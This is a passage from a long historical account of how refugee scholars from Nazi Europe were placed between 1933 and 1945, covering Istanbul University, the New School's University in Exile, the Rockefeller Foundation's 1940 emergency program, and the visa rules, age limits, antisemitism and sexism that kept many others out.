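According to Refugee History, most of the exiles stayed only a short time before moving to Britain or the United States. But another We Refugees Archive page, *In the Shadow of Important Men*, says most left in the 1950s. The best available check is the census of dismissed Jewish academics by Becker and colleagues, which records 51 who were at Istanbul University at some point between 1934 and 1945, and 36 in all of Turkey in January 1945. At least 15 of the 51, nearly a third, had therefore left the country by then. The true number was probably higher, because the 36 include some who worked in Ankara and, it seems, some who had died in Turkey. Even so, the figures are more consistent with many scholars staying a long time than with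 most leaving quickly.

These numbers are much smaller than the totals in most accounts of the Turkish program. Willert writes that 800 to 1,000 German-speaking academics found refuge in Turkey. We Refugees Archive estimates about 300 employees, or about 1,000 people including their families, so Willert's figure probably counts relatives. The 300 also include Austrians, technicians, artists and government advisers, whom Becker and colleagues leave out.

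The exiles' position worsened after the war. Turkish nationalism was growing, and some professors lost their posts, including Landsberger, who went to Chicago in 1948. Auerbach had tried to end his contract in 1945 because he could no longer live on the salary. He accepted a new contract with higher pay but left for the United States in 1947. He had written *Mimesis*, his best-known book, in Istanbul.

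### The University in Exile

Alvin Johnson, the director of the New School, wanted to rebuild a whole faculty of exiled German social scientists in New York. He raised money for what he called the University in Exile, and it opened in October 1933 with fourteen refugee scholars. Malherek notes that its official name was the Graduate Faculty of Political and Social Science.

Johnson's faculty was new, so he did not have to persuade other departments to take refugees. Nobody had to give up a post for it, and American academics had less reason to resent the arrivals. A scholar given one of the Emergency Committee's honorary chairs usually joined a fully staffed department alone. At the New School, the exiles made up the department and could teach the subjects they knew without having to fit into a curriculum that Americans had designed.

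The disadvantage was that the New School depended on donations every year, without the government backing that Istanbul had. Paying fourteen professors $2,500 each, the minimum for a non-quota visa, would have cost $35,000 a year. If the donations had stopped, all fourteen would have needed new jobs at once. The University in Exile also could not help most of the dismissed scholars, because it was a faculty of social scientists.

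### Group and individual placement compared

For comparison, Cambridge took in more of these scholars than any other university. They came over several years through individual invitations, Council grants and college funds rather than through a single large agreement. The last column of the table comes from Becker and colleagues.

| Host | Early intake | Dismissed Jewish academics there at any time, 1934–1945 |
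|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 31 research guests by May 1934 | 57 |
| Istanbul | 42 German academics by the end of 1933 | 51 |
| New School | 14 refugee scholars in October 1933 | 29 |

Istanbul hosted almost as many displaced scholars as Cambridge and more than Oxford, which had 44. The New School had 29, although some of them arrived only with the wartime rescue program of 1940. This was more than any other American institution, including Columbia (23) and Harvard (21). Neither host could have attracted so many people on reputation alone, because many German scholars saw Turkey as a remote place to work and the New School's graduate faculty did not exist until the exiles arrived.

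The totals don't measure length of stay, so a visitor who spent a few months in Cambridge counts the same as a professor who spent ten years in Istanbul. One person can also appear under several universities. The early figures better reflect the strength of group placement, which was giving many people a salary quickly. A professor in Istanbul had a chair, a five-year contract and often an institute to run, while a research guest at Cambridge had a desk or a laboratory bench and perhaps a small grant from the Council.

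Group placement reached only a small part of the people who needed help. Istanbul and the New School together account for at most 80, or 6 percent, of the 1,327 academics whom Becker and colleagues could trace. The United States had taken in 473 of the 1,327 by 1945, and the great majority of those 473 had never worked at the New School.

Schwartz and Johnson each found one of the few hosts that wanted a whole group of foreign professors. Iran founded a university in Tehran in the same period and could have made a bargain like Schwartz's. But according to a chapter in Kubaseck and Seufert's collection, Iran already had academic ties with France, hired more French scholars, and largely passed up the chance to recruit the Germans.

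## The Rockefeller emergency program of 1940

About six months after the Rockefeller Foundation closed its fund for dismissed scholars, its officers began planning another program. From 1933 to 1939 universities had chosen the scholars and asked the Foundation to share the cost. In the summer of 1940 the Foundation decided to choose the scholars itself and try to get them out of Europe.

### Why the old method no longer worked

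The earlier fund had done well in the United States by its own standards. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1940* (1940) counts 122 scholars the foundation had helped place there, 99 of whom had permanent posts by the end of 1939. But permanent appointments took long negotiations, and according to the foundation's *Annual Report 1945* (1945), scholars in the earlier program had generally already escaped to America by the time a university asked for a grant.

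Between April and June 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France. Some of the scholars now in danger had already fled Germany or Austria. US Treasury rules now blocked payments to the occupied countries, so the Foundation couldn't pay scholars to keep working there and could support only those who left. That autumn the French government at Vichy began dismissing Jewish professors.

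### Willits and Appleget

On 3 June 1940, shortly before the fall of Paris, Joseph Willits, director of the Foundation's social science division, proposed a new program in a memorandum, "If Hitler Wins". In the memorandum, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes at length, Willits expected that millions of people would need new homes and that the Foundation would come under enormous pressure to provide relief. He wanted it to decide in advance which small part of the task to take on. For the social sciences, he suggested relocating the best scholars from France, Britain and other conquered countries.

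Willits also thought that American universities would gain. He wanted to "shop for the best" and do it "cold-bloodedly", because he assumed that a first-class scholar would have no future under Nazi rule. Philanthropy Daily reports that he had in mind 100 British and 75 French scholars, and that he expected an "elbows out" attitude towards them on American campuses. Most of the scholars in this first version of the plan had not lost their posts, and the British would need to leave only if Britain lost the war.

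The proposal was a sharp change for the Foundation. As recently as November 1939, its president, Raymond Fosdick, had written in a letter quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center that "detachment and objectivity" were essential if the Foundation was to remain an international force.

Willits repeated the proposal after German troops entered Paris in mid-June, and the officers argued about it for weeks. On 9 July Thomas Appleget, a vice-president, opposed it. He predicted that scholars would overwhelm the Foundation with requests and that those it passed over would resent it. He also thought that people would inevitably confuse the "hardboiled desire to save intellect" with the humanitarian desire to save lives. He suggested giving $100,000 to Stephen Duggan's Institute of International Education instead.

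Two days later, after talking to people inside and outside the Foundation, Appleget changed his mind. He wrote that no other organization was as well equipped to select the scholars, and that delegating the decision would be "a meaningless smoke screen".

Appleget had not answered his own objections. He seems to have concluded that the Foundation would be responsible for the choice even if Duggan made it, presumably because everyone would know whose money it was, so it might as well rely on its own officers, who had been visiting European universities since the 1920s. But his warning about confusion proved accurate. When Earl Hamilton of Duke University recommended the French historian Marc Bloch to Willits that October, he described helping Bloch both as "an act of charity" and as a way to save an original mind.

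### The plan and its five criteria

In September 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation approved a plan to bring up to 100 scholars to the United States in two years. The Foundation's *Annual Report 1942* (1942) names the New School for Social Research as the main agency and gives its administrative budget as $35,000. Using a method the US State Department had agreed to, the New School or another American institution cabled each chosen scholar an offer of a two-year teaching contract and travel expenses. Two other American funders, the Carnegie Corporation and the Belgian American Educational Foundation, also took part.

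It is not clear how much of the cost the Foundation paid. In its 1940 report, it described the grants as sufficient for travel and two years' maintenance, but in its 1945 report it said that it had supplied only a portion of the funds. In 1940 it made 56 grants totaling $266,350, or about $4,750 each. Two years at the $2,500 minimum for a non-quota visa would have cost $5,000, excluding travel, so other donors or the hosts must have paid part of the cost in at least some cases.

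The Archive Center lists five criteria. The program was for scholars who:

- ranked among the leading people in their subject
- were still of an age to do productive work
- had lost their posts, and were usually at some risk because of their religion, race or politics
- could be expected to strengthen American universities
- had a guaranteed teaching job for two years or more.

A scholar who met all five requirements still needed a visa, usually a non-quota visa under section 4(d) of the Immigration Act, and the visa rules did not always match the program's.

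The requirement of a guaranteed post came from the visa rules. It also protected the Foundation, because a scholar on a shorter contract would soon have needed more money. But it was much easier to meet than the old fund's demand that permanent employment be practically certain. The New School could promise dozens of people two years' work without planning to keep them afterward, and it received 45 of the 56 grants made in 1940.

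The requirement that scholars had lost their posts was hard to reconcile with the visa rule, which called for two recent years of teaching. A French professor whom Vichy had dismissed a few months earlier could still come close to meeting the visa rule. A German who had not taught since 1933 might be in greater danger but had a much weaker claim to a visa.

Danger and poverty alone did not qualify a refugee for help. A file at the University at Albany, *Mayer, Hans, Undated*, contains an appeal for Hans Mayer, a refugee in Switzerland who felt politically endangered and had lost his income when a research institute closed. Alvin Johnson of the New School sent the principles for choosing refugees to a correspondent at Princeton, who replied in August 1941 that he quite understood. The reply suggests that Johnson had turned Mayer down.

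Although Section 4(d) did not require eminence, an eminent professor could prove their status more easily, and a university would more readily sign a contract by cable for someone whose work it already knew. Most assistants and young researchers would have failed both the Foundation's test and the consul's.

The Foundation itself set the age limit, which made sense mainly because the scholars were supposed to find permanent jobs later. In *Letter from Alvin Johnson to Georg Bredig, April 1941* (Johnson 1941), the New School's director told the chemist Bredig that Alfred Reis was over the limit and had not been considered. Reis was 58 or 59. Bloch was 54 when the Foundation invited him, and the physiologist Otto Meyerhof, whom it also helped, was 56. The limit was apparently only slightly above 56, unless the officers made exceptions for famous people.

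The visa rules also contained no test of whether a scholar would improve American universities. This criterion, the closest to Willits's original memorandum, could only reduce the number of people who qualified.

In other respects the program soon moved away from Willits's plan. The 56 scholars who received grants in 1940 included 19 Germans, 11 French, seven Poles, five Austrians and five Russians, but nobody from Britain, which had not been conquered. More than two-fifths came from Germany and Austria, whose scholars the Foundation had already helped in the 1930s.

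### Makinsky in Lisbon

Two Foundation officers, Alexander Makinsky and Daniel O'Brien, stayed in Europe to arrange visas and travel. The Foundation closed its Paris office in June 1940. According to the Hoover Institution's *Overview of the Alexander Makinsky diary* (2008), Makinsky recorded how the staff and other foreigners left Paris and then La Baule, on the Atlantic coast, between 8 and 25 June. By the end of July he was working from a temporary office in Lisbon. Portugal was neutral, and ships still sailed from there to the United States.

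There were far too few places for the people trying to travel from Lisbon to America. On 31 July Makinsky wrote to Alan Gregg, who directed the Foundation's medical sciences division, that 20,000 people in Lisbon were ready to leave for America. He said that most were quite well off and that practically all of them would pay much more than the real price of a ticket. He hoped Gregg would understand what this meant, and was presumably referring to bribes. People who offered only the normal fare were at a disadvantage, and Makinsky, who was trying to reserve places without paying in full at once, had no chance.

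Although the Rockefeller Foundation was one of the richest in the world, its money was in New York, and its procedures were designed for grants to universities, which could wait a few weeks for payment, as a shipping clerk in Lisbon would not. The Philanthropy Roundtable reports that officers sometimes diverted money from other funds, or used their own, to complete a relocation.

### Otto Meyerhof

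Meyerhof had won the Nobel Prize for Medicine in 1922. In 1938 he was forced out of his post at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute because he was Jewish, and he moved to Paris with his family. When the Germans invaded France, he wrote to the Foundation for help. He easily met the criteria, and in July 1940 the University of Pennsylvania offered him a position.

Later that month Makinsky thought he had found places on a ship for the Meyerhofs, but he lost the reservation for lack of funds. Even with tickets, they would have needed permission to leave France. They had American visas, but the armistice between France and Germany barred German refugees in France from leaving. Officials from the Foundation, the university and the State Department tried to obtain exit papers for them but failed.

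The Foundation had run out of legal methods, so Meyerhof turned to the Unitarian Service Committee, an American relief organization, which smuggled him and his wife out of France. They crossed the Pyrenees on foot. At the border the Spanish authorities detained the couple and threatened to deport them, but released them after the US consulate intervened. They reached Lisbon and sailed in October, about three months after the university's offer.

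Just before his ship left, Otto Meyerhof wrote from on board to thank Alexander Makinsky for his "incessant help and interest" (*Thank-you Letter from Otto Meyerhof to Alexander Makinsky*, Meyerhof 1940). Meyerhof's son Walter apparently did not travel with him. *Brief* (Makinsky 1940), a letter from Lisbon listed in a German archive catalogue, concerns an American visa for Walter. A copy was enclosed with another letter dated 10 November. Meyerhof worked in Philadelphia until his death in 1951.

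Meyerhof is usually counted as one of the program's successes. He needed the post and the visas, but he would probably have stayed in France if another organization had not been willing to break French law.

### Marc Bloch

Bloch, who was of Jewish descent, taught economic history at the Sorbonne and had co-founded the *Annales*, an influential history journal. He left his chair to serve as a captain in the French army, and after the defeat he wrote a book about its causes. The Foundation invited him in October 1940, the same month Hamilton recommended him.

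The visas took six months. In April 1941 Bloch learned that he, his wife and four of their six children could have them, but the two eldest would have to wait until June. These two were probably too old for their father's non-quota visa to cover them, and had to apply separately. The same rule may be why Makinsky had to write about Walter Meyerhof.

Makinsky began arranging travel for the first group, but Bloch and his wife would not leave without the others. George Strode, who worked in the Foundation's health division, gives a slightly different account in *Telegram from George K. Strode with updates on refugee scholars* (1941), in which Bloch was unwilling to leave without his mother, his wife and five children. Both accounts put the party at eight. The telegram also mentions two other scholars who were stuck, one hoping for an exit permit and a visa, and the other with neither.

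On 28 April Makinsky wrote that he was "completely out of sympathy" with Bloch's decision, because Bloch would never find eight places on one boat unless he waited until late autumn. This was a realistic view from Lisbon, where single berths were hard to get, but Bloch had to consider what might happen to any children he left behind.

Then the French government barred men between 18 and 40, including Bloch's eldest sons, from leaving the country. On 31 July he wrote to Johnson at the New School that he and his wife could not leave them. He added that nobody could tell how long the ban would last, or what would happen to people under the racial laws. By then he could get little help from Makinsky's office, because the Rockefeller Foundation closed it that month, according to its *Annual Report 1941* (1941).

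Bloch joined the French Resistance in 1942, and the Gestapo shot him in June 1944.

The Archive Center writes that Bloch's decision to stay proved fatal, which is true but incomplete. If all the visas had come through in April, the family could at least have tried to leave on separate ships before the ban. The program treated a scholar as one person with one contract, but Bloch also needed visas and passage for his family, which were harder to get than the contract.

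### What happened to the 89 grants

The Archive Center's final count is 89 grants under the emergency program. Of the scholars offered them, 52 (58 percent) reached the United States and took up teaching posts. Six others accepted and spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe. The Foundation canceled the remaining 31 grants because the scholar either could not leave or declined the offer.

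The Foundation's figures at the end of 1942 were slightly different, with 92 invitations, 51 arrivals, 38 cancellations and three offers still open. The final total probably leaves out offers that came to nothing, though this does not fully explain the difference.

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the 31 cancellations that shows how many scholars chose to stay and how many could not leave, although Bloch's case shows that the distinction was not always clear. Another Albany file, *Ehrlich, Ludwik, Undated*, concerns a Polish international lawyer who had served as a judge at the World Court in The Hague. Ehrlich sent word that his situation was possibly dangerous. Because his wife was American, he thought he might be allowed to leave if a formal invitation reached him through the US embassy in Berlin. In December 1940 the Foundation granted $6,000 for him, enough for two years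 at the minimum salary and $1,000 for travel, but it canceled the grant in June 1942.

Of the 51 scholars who had arrived by the end of 1942, 32 went to the New School and 19 to other institutions. The New School posts were temporary, and the scholars were supposed to find regular jobs elsewhere. By that date, 14 of the 32 had moved on or were working at other institutions, while 18 were still at the New School. The 32 included 14 social scientists, 12 humanities scholars, five natural scientists, and one medical scientist.

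The Foundation spent a small additional sum to help the scholars find jobs. In 1941 it gave the Emergency Committee $10,000 for an assistant, travel and secretarial help to look for regular posts. It also gave the New School $2,500 to buy apparatus for scholars or pay for short trips, including some to look for work. The New School received $44,234 in all to administer the program, or about $850 for each of the 52 scholars who arrived.

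### Closing the program in 1942

In the spring of 1942 the officers began to discuss ending the program. On 11 May Willits wrote to a colleague, Roger Evans, that it had never been intended as relief, although relief considerations had influenced some cases. He argued that the program was turning into relief the longer it went on, and recommended winding it up as soon as the Foundation could do so without abandoning the original aim or losing goodwill.

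Willits's position was consistent with his 1940 memorandum, which had recommended choosing a small, defined task so that the Foundation could resist pressure to become a relief organization. But while a scholar left behind in June 1940 might have expected to lose a career, by May 1942 the Germans were deporting Jews to death camps. The Archive Center notes that the officers found the criteria harder to follow as they realized that people who could not leave might not survive.

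The confusion Appleget had predicted did arise, and Willits used it as a reason to stop. Another funder might have responded by relaxing the criteria.

The decision may not have led to many deaths. The two-year plan was due to end in July 1942 anyway, and the Foundation had already sent nearly all the invitations it had planned. The Lisbon office had been closed for ten months, Germany no longer let Jews emigrate, and the United States was at war. Still, people could sometimes get out of unoccupied France until German troops took it over in November 1942, so keeping the program open that summer might have saved a few more people.

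### Elitism and the limits on visas

The charge of elitism covers both the emergency program and the earlier fund. The Archive Center replies by pointing to immigration quotas, but these explain the size of the emergency program no better than that of the earlier fund, since the Foundation was again mostly seeking non-quota visas. Those visas could be slow to arrive, and the delays certainly mattered to Bloch. However, the Foundation itself had set the limit of 100 scholars, and it came close with 92 invitations. Money was not short either, since the 56 grants of 1940 took up less than 3 percent of the Foundation's appropriations that year.

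The Foundation could also have invited more scholars than it expected to arrive, since it canceled the grant and kept most or all of the money when someone could not leave. If it had invited 200 people and 58 percent had arrived, the program would have brought over about 116 instead of 52. The real figure would probably have been lower, because the additional scholars would have needed exit permits and ship places that Makinsky was already struggling to find. Some would also have taken berths from other refugees. But some of the additional scholars would very likely have got through.

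Visa rules better explain whom the Foundation chose. Non-quota visas were for professors, so the Foundation would have had trouble getting young researchers into the country even if it had wanted to help them. But the Foundation itself chose to set an age limit and to emphasize the benefit to American universities, and visa rules did not require it to reject Reis for being too old.

The Foundation could also help scholars outside the United States without needing American visas for them. In 1942 it made a grant to Oxford University Press for refugee scholars, probably for the fund that Kenneth Sisam distributed in Britain. It could presumably have made more such grants for scholars who had reached a safe country but had no income.

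The officers could defend choosing scholars without appealing to visas, since they could not save everyone and knew more about scholarship than about refugees. The Foundation admitted in its 1940 report that such efforts might be "hopelessly inadequate".

### The Foundation's total from 1933 to 1945

The Foundation ended all its aid to refugee scholars in 1945. By its own count, it had spent $1,410,778 (often rounded up to nearly $1.5 million) on 303 scholars, or about $4,650 each. It had appropriated $775,000 by the end of 1939, which leaves about $636,000, or 45 percent of the total, for 1940 to 1945.

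Of the 303 scholars, 191 were German, 36 French and 30 Austrian, and the other 46 came from nine other countries. Social scientists were the largest group, with 113 people, followed by 73 natural scientists, 59 scholars in the humanities and 58 in medicine. Scholars in medicine made up 22 percent of those helped by the end of 1939, but only about 13 percent of those added later. The Foundation counted seven Nobel laureates among the refugees. The Archive Center counts six, plus another six who won the prize afterwards.

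The Rockefeller Foundation reported that most of the 303 scholars had found satisfactory permanent posts in America. It did not give separate results for the emergency program, whose scholars had started with less security than those in the earlier program.

According to the Archive Center, the Foundation's total of 303 scholars aided includes all 89 emergency grants. If so, 37 of the 303 never reached the United States under the program, and the Foundation helped to place about 266. But the list of nationalities for the 303 includes no Norwegians, although three Norwegians received grants in 1940, so the Foundation may have left at least some of the canceled grants out of its total.

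## The scholars who were not placed

The 37 scholars who won Rockefeller emergency grants but never reached America had at least received an offer. Most people who wrote to American universities and committees received none, including the great majority of the 6,000 who appealed to the Emergency Committee. The fullest account of them is *Well Worth Saving* (2019) by Laurel Leff, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, who studied the letters in which universities, foundations and committees discussed whom to take.

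### Leff's argument

Leff thinks historians have paid too much attention to famous arrivals such as Albert Einstein and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, leaving the impression that nearly every important scholar escaped. The book follows eight lesser-known people who were still in Europe at the end of the 1930s: the physicists Hedwig Kohn and Marie Anna Schirmann, the zoologist Leonore Brecher, the historians Hedwig Hintze and Käthe Spiegel, the jurist Max Fleischmann, the literary scholar Michel Gorlin and the musicologist Mieczyslaw Kolinski. According to The Nation's review of the book, *WWII’s Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, only one of the eight obtained both an American teaching offer and a non-quota visa. Leff concludes that refugees had a real chance only if they were "world-class and well connected", middle-aged, politically moderate and not "too Jewish".

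Leff chose these eight partly because they struggled, so their stories can show how refusals happened, but not how common they were or that a refusal usually meant death. Horowitz's (2020) interview with Leff, *Ordinary Courage*, opens with the claim that the scholars who failed to get visas perished. Leff was more careful in Northeastern University's *Professors uncover lost stories of WWII refugee-scholars*, where she pointed out that some of those the Emergency Committee refused found jobs on their own, went to other countries or came on ordinary visas. Kolinski had an offer from Northwestern University but could not leave Belgium. He hid there during the German occupation and later taught at the University of Toronto.

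Norwood (2021), reviewing Leff's *Well Worth Saving*, largely agrees with Leff but thinks the book is too lenient toward the Emergency Committee. The Committee refused to sponsor a mass anti-Nazi rally at Madison Square Garden in March 1934, and its secretary, Stephen Duggan, promoted student exchanges with Nazi Germany throughout the 1930s. Norwood also reports Leff's finding that the Committee, insisting it was "not an employment service", would not send universities the names of available scholars until 1940. This is hard to reconcile with the printed list of 1936, which the Committee published jointly with the Council and the Notgemeinschaft. Perhaps the Committee was willing to put its name to a list but not to recommend people from it.

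### How US officials read section 4(d)

Section 4(d) of the Immigration Act set no limit on how many professors could enter the United States. But the State Department and its consuls kept the number low by interpreting the section's conditions narrowly, as Leff explained to Inside Higher Ed.

They took the two-year rule literally and refused anyone who had not taught continuously right up to emigrating. On this reading, a gap of a few months broke the record, so a lecturer whom the Nazis dismissed in May 1933 was already ineligible by that autumn. A war veteran who kept his chair until December 1935 had a better claim in early 1936 than a colleague who had been out of work since 1933.

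A dismissed scholar could in principle make up for a gap in teaching experience by teaching somewhere else first, for example in Istanbul. But US officials counted only classroom teaching, which excluded librarians and full-time researchers, and the American job had to involve classroom teaching too. A US consul would probably not have accepted the work that the Council's research guests were doing in British laboratories.

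Officials also decided which European institutions' teachers counted as professors. They excluded Berlin's Jewish seminary, so its teachers could not qualify however long they had taught. Finally, officials required a guaranteed American appointment of at least one year, and sometimes two. Norwood notes that the appointments the Emergency Committee supported shrank from two years to one in 1940, which must have made a two-year guarantee harder to get.

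Consuls did not apply the rules uniformly. Only one of Leff's eight got both an offer and a non-quota visa. This was probably Kohn, who by then had not held a university post for years.

Leff attributes the State Department's attitude to xenophobia and antisemitism. Officials tended to assume that German professors were socialists or communists who would indoctrinate students, and in 1933 George Messersmith, a consul in Berlin, called them "a very different type of man" from American professors. One consul's opinion is weak evidence about a whole department, but the treatment of ordinary immigrants also supports Leff's explanation. From 1933 to 1945 the United States admitted about 200,000 refugees from Nazi Europe, when the quotas would have allowed 550,000. Quotas were mostly or completely full only in 1938 and 1939, so in other years a scholar who failed the test for professors could have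 come as an ordinary immigrant if the consul had been willing. But consuls could refuse anyone they thought might become a "public charge" (dependent on public support), and they could easily suspect that of an unemployed professor.

Between 1933 and 1941, only 944 people received non-quota visas as professors, about 105 a year, not counting their wives and children. Leff believes that "thousands and thousands" could have come. This may be too high for university teachers alone, since the Council's register had 2,212 names from five countries in the summer of 1939. The register was incomplete, and Germany had not yet conquered Poland or France, but a substantial minority of the scholars who had held university posts may still have received these visas. The share was much smaller among all the people who wanted academic work in America, many of whom would not have qualified even under a generous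 reading of section 4(d). Nobody knows how many other scholars arrived under the quotas, because the immigration service did not record quota immigrants by profession.

### Age

Universities looked for people in the middle of their careers. They suspected that younger scholars would compete with Americans, so Richard Courant advised the Council in 1935 to hold back the mathematician Fritz John. Rescue committees sometimes made the same rule. The Canadian committee founded in Toronto in 1939 promised in its appeal for funds that its refugees would not block the advancement of Canadian students.

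The upper age limit could be low. In *Rescue Our Family From a Living Death*, a study of the University of Toronto's archives, Stortz (2003) quotes a letter from the mathematician J. L. Synge, who was visiting Princeton and reported Einstein's remark about a refugee in need of work, that "no university could be expected to take on a man of 50". In 1941 a member of Toronto's staff wondered whether a candidate of 43 or 44 would have the enthusiasm of a younger man. Practice was somewhat more generous, since the Emergency Committee supported the mathematician Max Dehn when he was at least 60.

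Administrators also worried about having to pay pensions to people who had worked for them only briefly. A college that took a scholar for two years on outside money owed no pension, but the scholar might still expect one, as Felix Bernstein did when he approached Columbia in 1952. Older scholars therefore did better with a plan that did not involve a job. American geographers raised enough money to move Alfred Philippson, a 77-year-old professor from Bonn, to Switzerland with his family and support them there. Literary Hub reports that the plan failed because the Swiss finance ministry would not license depositing the money in a Swiss bank. The Nazis sent the family to the Theresienstadt ghetto. Philippson spent three years there and survived the war.

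### Reputation and field

Scholars whom no American knew had to write to strangers. Victor Egon Fleischmann, a 51-year-old with degrees in medicine, law and history from Vienna, wrote to the biochemist Phoebus Levene at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York and explained that he had no friends or relatives in the United States. Levene apparently did not help. On 31 August 1940 the Nazis deported Fleischmann to Dachau, where he died four months later.

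Levene helped refugees without an organization behind him. About forty scholars had contacted him, and he thought himself lucky to have placed about five. Gustav Kollmann, a biochemist who had fled Vienna for the Netherlands without money, asked for his fare to America, and Levene sent $30. Leff could not find out what happened to Kollmann. Regine Kapeller-Adler, who had developed a widely used pregnancy test, asked for any position, however modest, for the sake of her husband and four-year-old daughter. Levene answered that he had already given as many affidavits (sworn promises to support an immigrant) as he could afford, and that the chance of a medical post was practically nil. She found work at the University of Edinburgh instead.

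The dean of surgery at Toronto rejected one researcher, saying that the university "would gain nothing by inviting him here". Letters and publication lists were a weak basis for judging what a university would gain, though it was entitled to ask. Shindler's *Review of Laurel Leff's Well Worth Saving* mentions that George Washington University received advice not to hire Edward Teller, who later led the development of the hydrogen bomb.

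A scholar's field mattered partly because some disciplines organized to help displaced colleagues. Between 120 and 150 mathematicians reached the United States, although prejudice against Jews and foreigners was common in American mathematics departments. Leff credits a few prominent people who pressed for their hiring, including Oswald Veblen, Roland Richardson and Max Mason, a mathematician who was president of the Rockefeller Foundation until 1936. American historians did very little for their colleagues, and almost no historians came on non-quota visas with an American appointment. Mathematicians also had the advantage of needing less English than historians and being able to teach the same course in any country. Psychologists organized too, but with less success. In early 1939 their professional association sent every American psychology department a list of about a hundred people in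 need. The list had grown to 150 by the end of April, and by the end of the year the association's committee claimed 12 placements.

The historian Friedrich Engel-Janosi was one of those without an opening. The University of Vienna had dismissed him, and he could no longer use archives or libraries there. He wrote to Toronto, where the rescue committee took up his case with nearby McMaster University. Its chancellor replied in December 1939 that there was nothing for him, and added, "How sad these cases are". Engel-Janosi found work in the United States.

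Some people might have changed fields. Carl Friedrich of Harvard and David Riesman, then a young law professor at Buffalo, asked law schools and journalism schools to admit refugee lawyers and journalists for retraining. About thirty law schools took part, and Leff says the people they admitted did fairly well. The journalism schools refused, and their refusal first led Leff to look into university hiring.

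### Political suspicion

Universities wanted neither communists nor fascists. According to Shindler, the Rockefeller Foundation tended to reject Jews with communist sympathies. Norwood adds that administrators distrusted people who opposed the Nazis too ardently and, after 1940, opponents of the Vichy government in France. The political activity for which the Nazis had dismissed a scholar could therefore also count against him in America.

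Scholars refused for their politics are harder to identify than those refused for their age, probably because an administrator could always give a different reason. The pressure on administrators is better documented. In 1935 a man named Davidson complained to the University of Toronto's president, Henry John Cody, that a Jew was going to teach Karl Marx in an extension course, and threatened to stop the university from using taxpayers' money for "Moscow propaganda". Cody replied that the instructor was a Toronto graduate and not a communist. He could not have said that a refugee was a Toronto graduate, and would have had trouble proving that one was not a communist.

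### "Too Jewish"

Hamilton College in New York State told the Emergency Committee that it would consider only "Aryans". Dartmouth College would accept a professor of Jewish descent only if he did not seem "too Jewish", a condition that ruled out Marc Bloch in 1940. In 1938 the president of Northeastern wrote that he wanted no Jews, and referred to how they smelled. Many departments followed a "one-Jew rule", under which a department with one Jewish member would not hire another Jew, whether refugee or American.

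People trying to help adapted to these demands by describing how "Aryan" a scholar looked, or by assuring a dean that someone was "not at all of the disagreeable type". Some scholars offered to be baptized. Baptism made no difference under the German ordinance of 1933, but American colleges were more willing to take converts and people with only one or two Jewish grandparents. Some of the refugees they hired were Jewish only by the Nazi definition.

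Antisemitism also raised the standard that Jews had to meet. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was willing to consider the very best refugees but feared "a deluge of medium and good men of the Jewish race" in scientific posts. Universities had always employed medium and good men, so Conant was objecting to Jews who were about as able as ordinary professors. Refusals for insufficient reputation are therefore hard to take at face value, because they could reflect a real standard, prejudice or both.

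These examples come from correspondence, so they cannot show what share of refusals antisemitism caused. It did not keep Jewish scholars out of every university, since at least half of the refugees Toronto hired were Jewish.

### Women

The women among Leff's eight scholars faced additional obstacles. Brecher and Schirmann had been denied the habilitation, the German and Austrian qualification for university lecturers, because they were women. This kept them in junior jobs, which later counted against them with American universities. The best-equipped American departments often would not hire women for research, and the women's colleges that did sometimes lacked suitable laboratories. Smithsonian magazine's *The Forgotten Women Scientists Who Fled the Holocaust for the United States* adds that many women scholars came to America as domestic servants and only then asked the Emergency Committee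 to help them return to academic work.

Brecher studied pigment in butterflies. In 1930 the geneticist L. C. Dunn invited her to spend part of a fellowship at Columbia, with a chance of a permanent job, but the US consul in Hamburg refused her a visitor's visa, apparently because she had suggested that she might stay. She went to Kiel, where the university closed her laboratory in 1933. That December she wrote to Dunn from Vienna, where the director of a biology institute was letting her live in one of its rooms in return for some office work. Dunn was by then helping to choose the Emergency Committee's grantees, but this connection did not lead to a post. The Nazis later deported Brecher to a killing site near Minsk and murdered her on arrival.

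Kohn's case was more urgent and went better. On 7 May 1940 the physicist Rudolf Ladenburg received a telegram at Princeton saying that the Germans would deport Kohn, a former student of his, to Poland within weeks. Sweden would let her in temporarily if she could show that she had a job in America. Princeton appointed only men, so Ladenburg turned to Esther Brunauer of the American Association of University Women, who wrote to the presidents of seven women's colleges on 25 May. *Laurel Leff ’78 Remembers the Scholars Blocked from Escaping Nazism* (Hunt, 2019) reprints the book's account of what followed. Meta Glass of Sweet Briar College offered Kohn a job the day after she received the letter. Wellesley College also made an offer, after considerable prodding, but the other five did not, although Kohn was a physicist who had held a university post and had an influential friend in Ladenburg.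 Kohn got into Sweden, crossed the Soviet Union on the Trans-Siberian railway and reached the United States by way of Japan.

Leff and colleagues at Northeastern University went through nearly 5,000 of the Emergency Committee's files and profiled 80 women in science and mathematics, of whom the Committee had supported four. Accounts of the Committee sometimes mention that it helped only four women, but that number comes from this project, which studied only those fields. The Committee turned down the other women profiled, including Elizabeth Rona, a Hungarian nuclear chemist, and Marguerite Lwoff, a French microbiologist whose husband later won a Nobel Prize for work in the field they shared. Many of those it refused reached safety anyway.

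The project left out the humanities and social sciences, so four is not the total for all women. The Committee also paid part of a fellowship for the art historian Rachel Wischnitzer, who reached New York from Paris in 1940. No count of all the women who applied seems to have been published.

It is also unclear whether the women in the project did worse than men. Four of the 80 women, or 5 percent, received support, close to the Committee's overall rate of 5.6 percent. But all 80 were scientists and mathematicians with files in the archive, and about 24 percent of everyone with a file there received support. By that comparison, the women did far worse. The second comparison is probably more accurate, though it may exaggerate the gap. A proper test would compare the women with men of the same rank and field, but even that would miss the effect of having denied women those ranks.

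Women's organizations filled part of the gap. *Aid to Refugees*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describes how the International Federation of University Women offered help almost as soon as the Nazis took power, with most of the work done in Britain. Until 1938 the British Federation of University Women supported only women scholars. In May 1938, two months after Germany annexed Austria, it set up a refugee committee and put Erna Hollitscher, a graduate of the University of Vienna, in charge. That summer it began helping university-educated women in all professions. A woman doctor or schoolteacher could then apply to the British Federation, whereas the Council would have had to send her elsewhere.

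### Nineteen scholars and five fellowships

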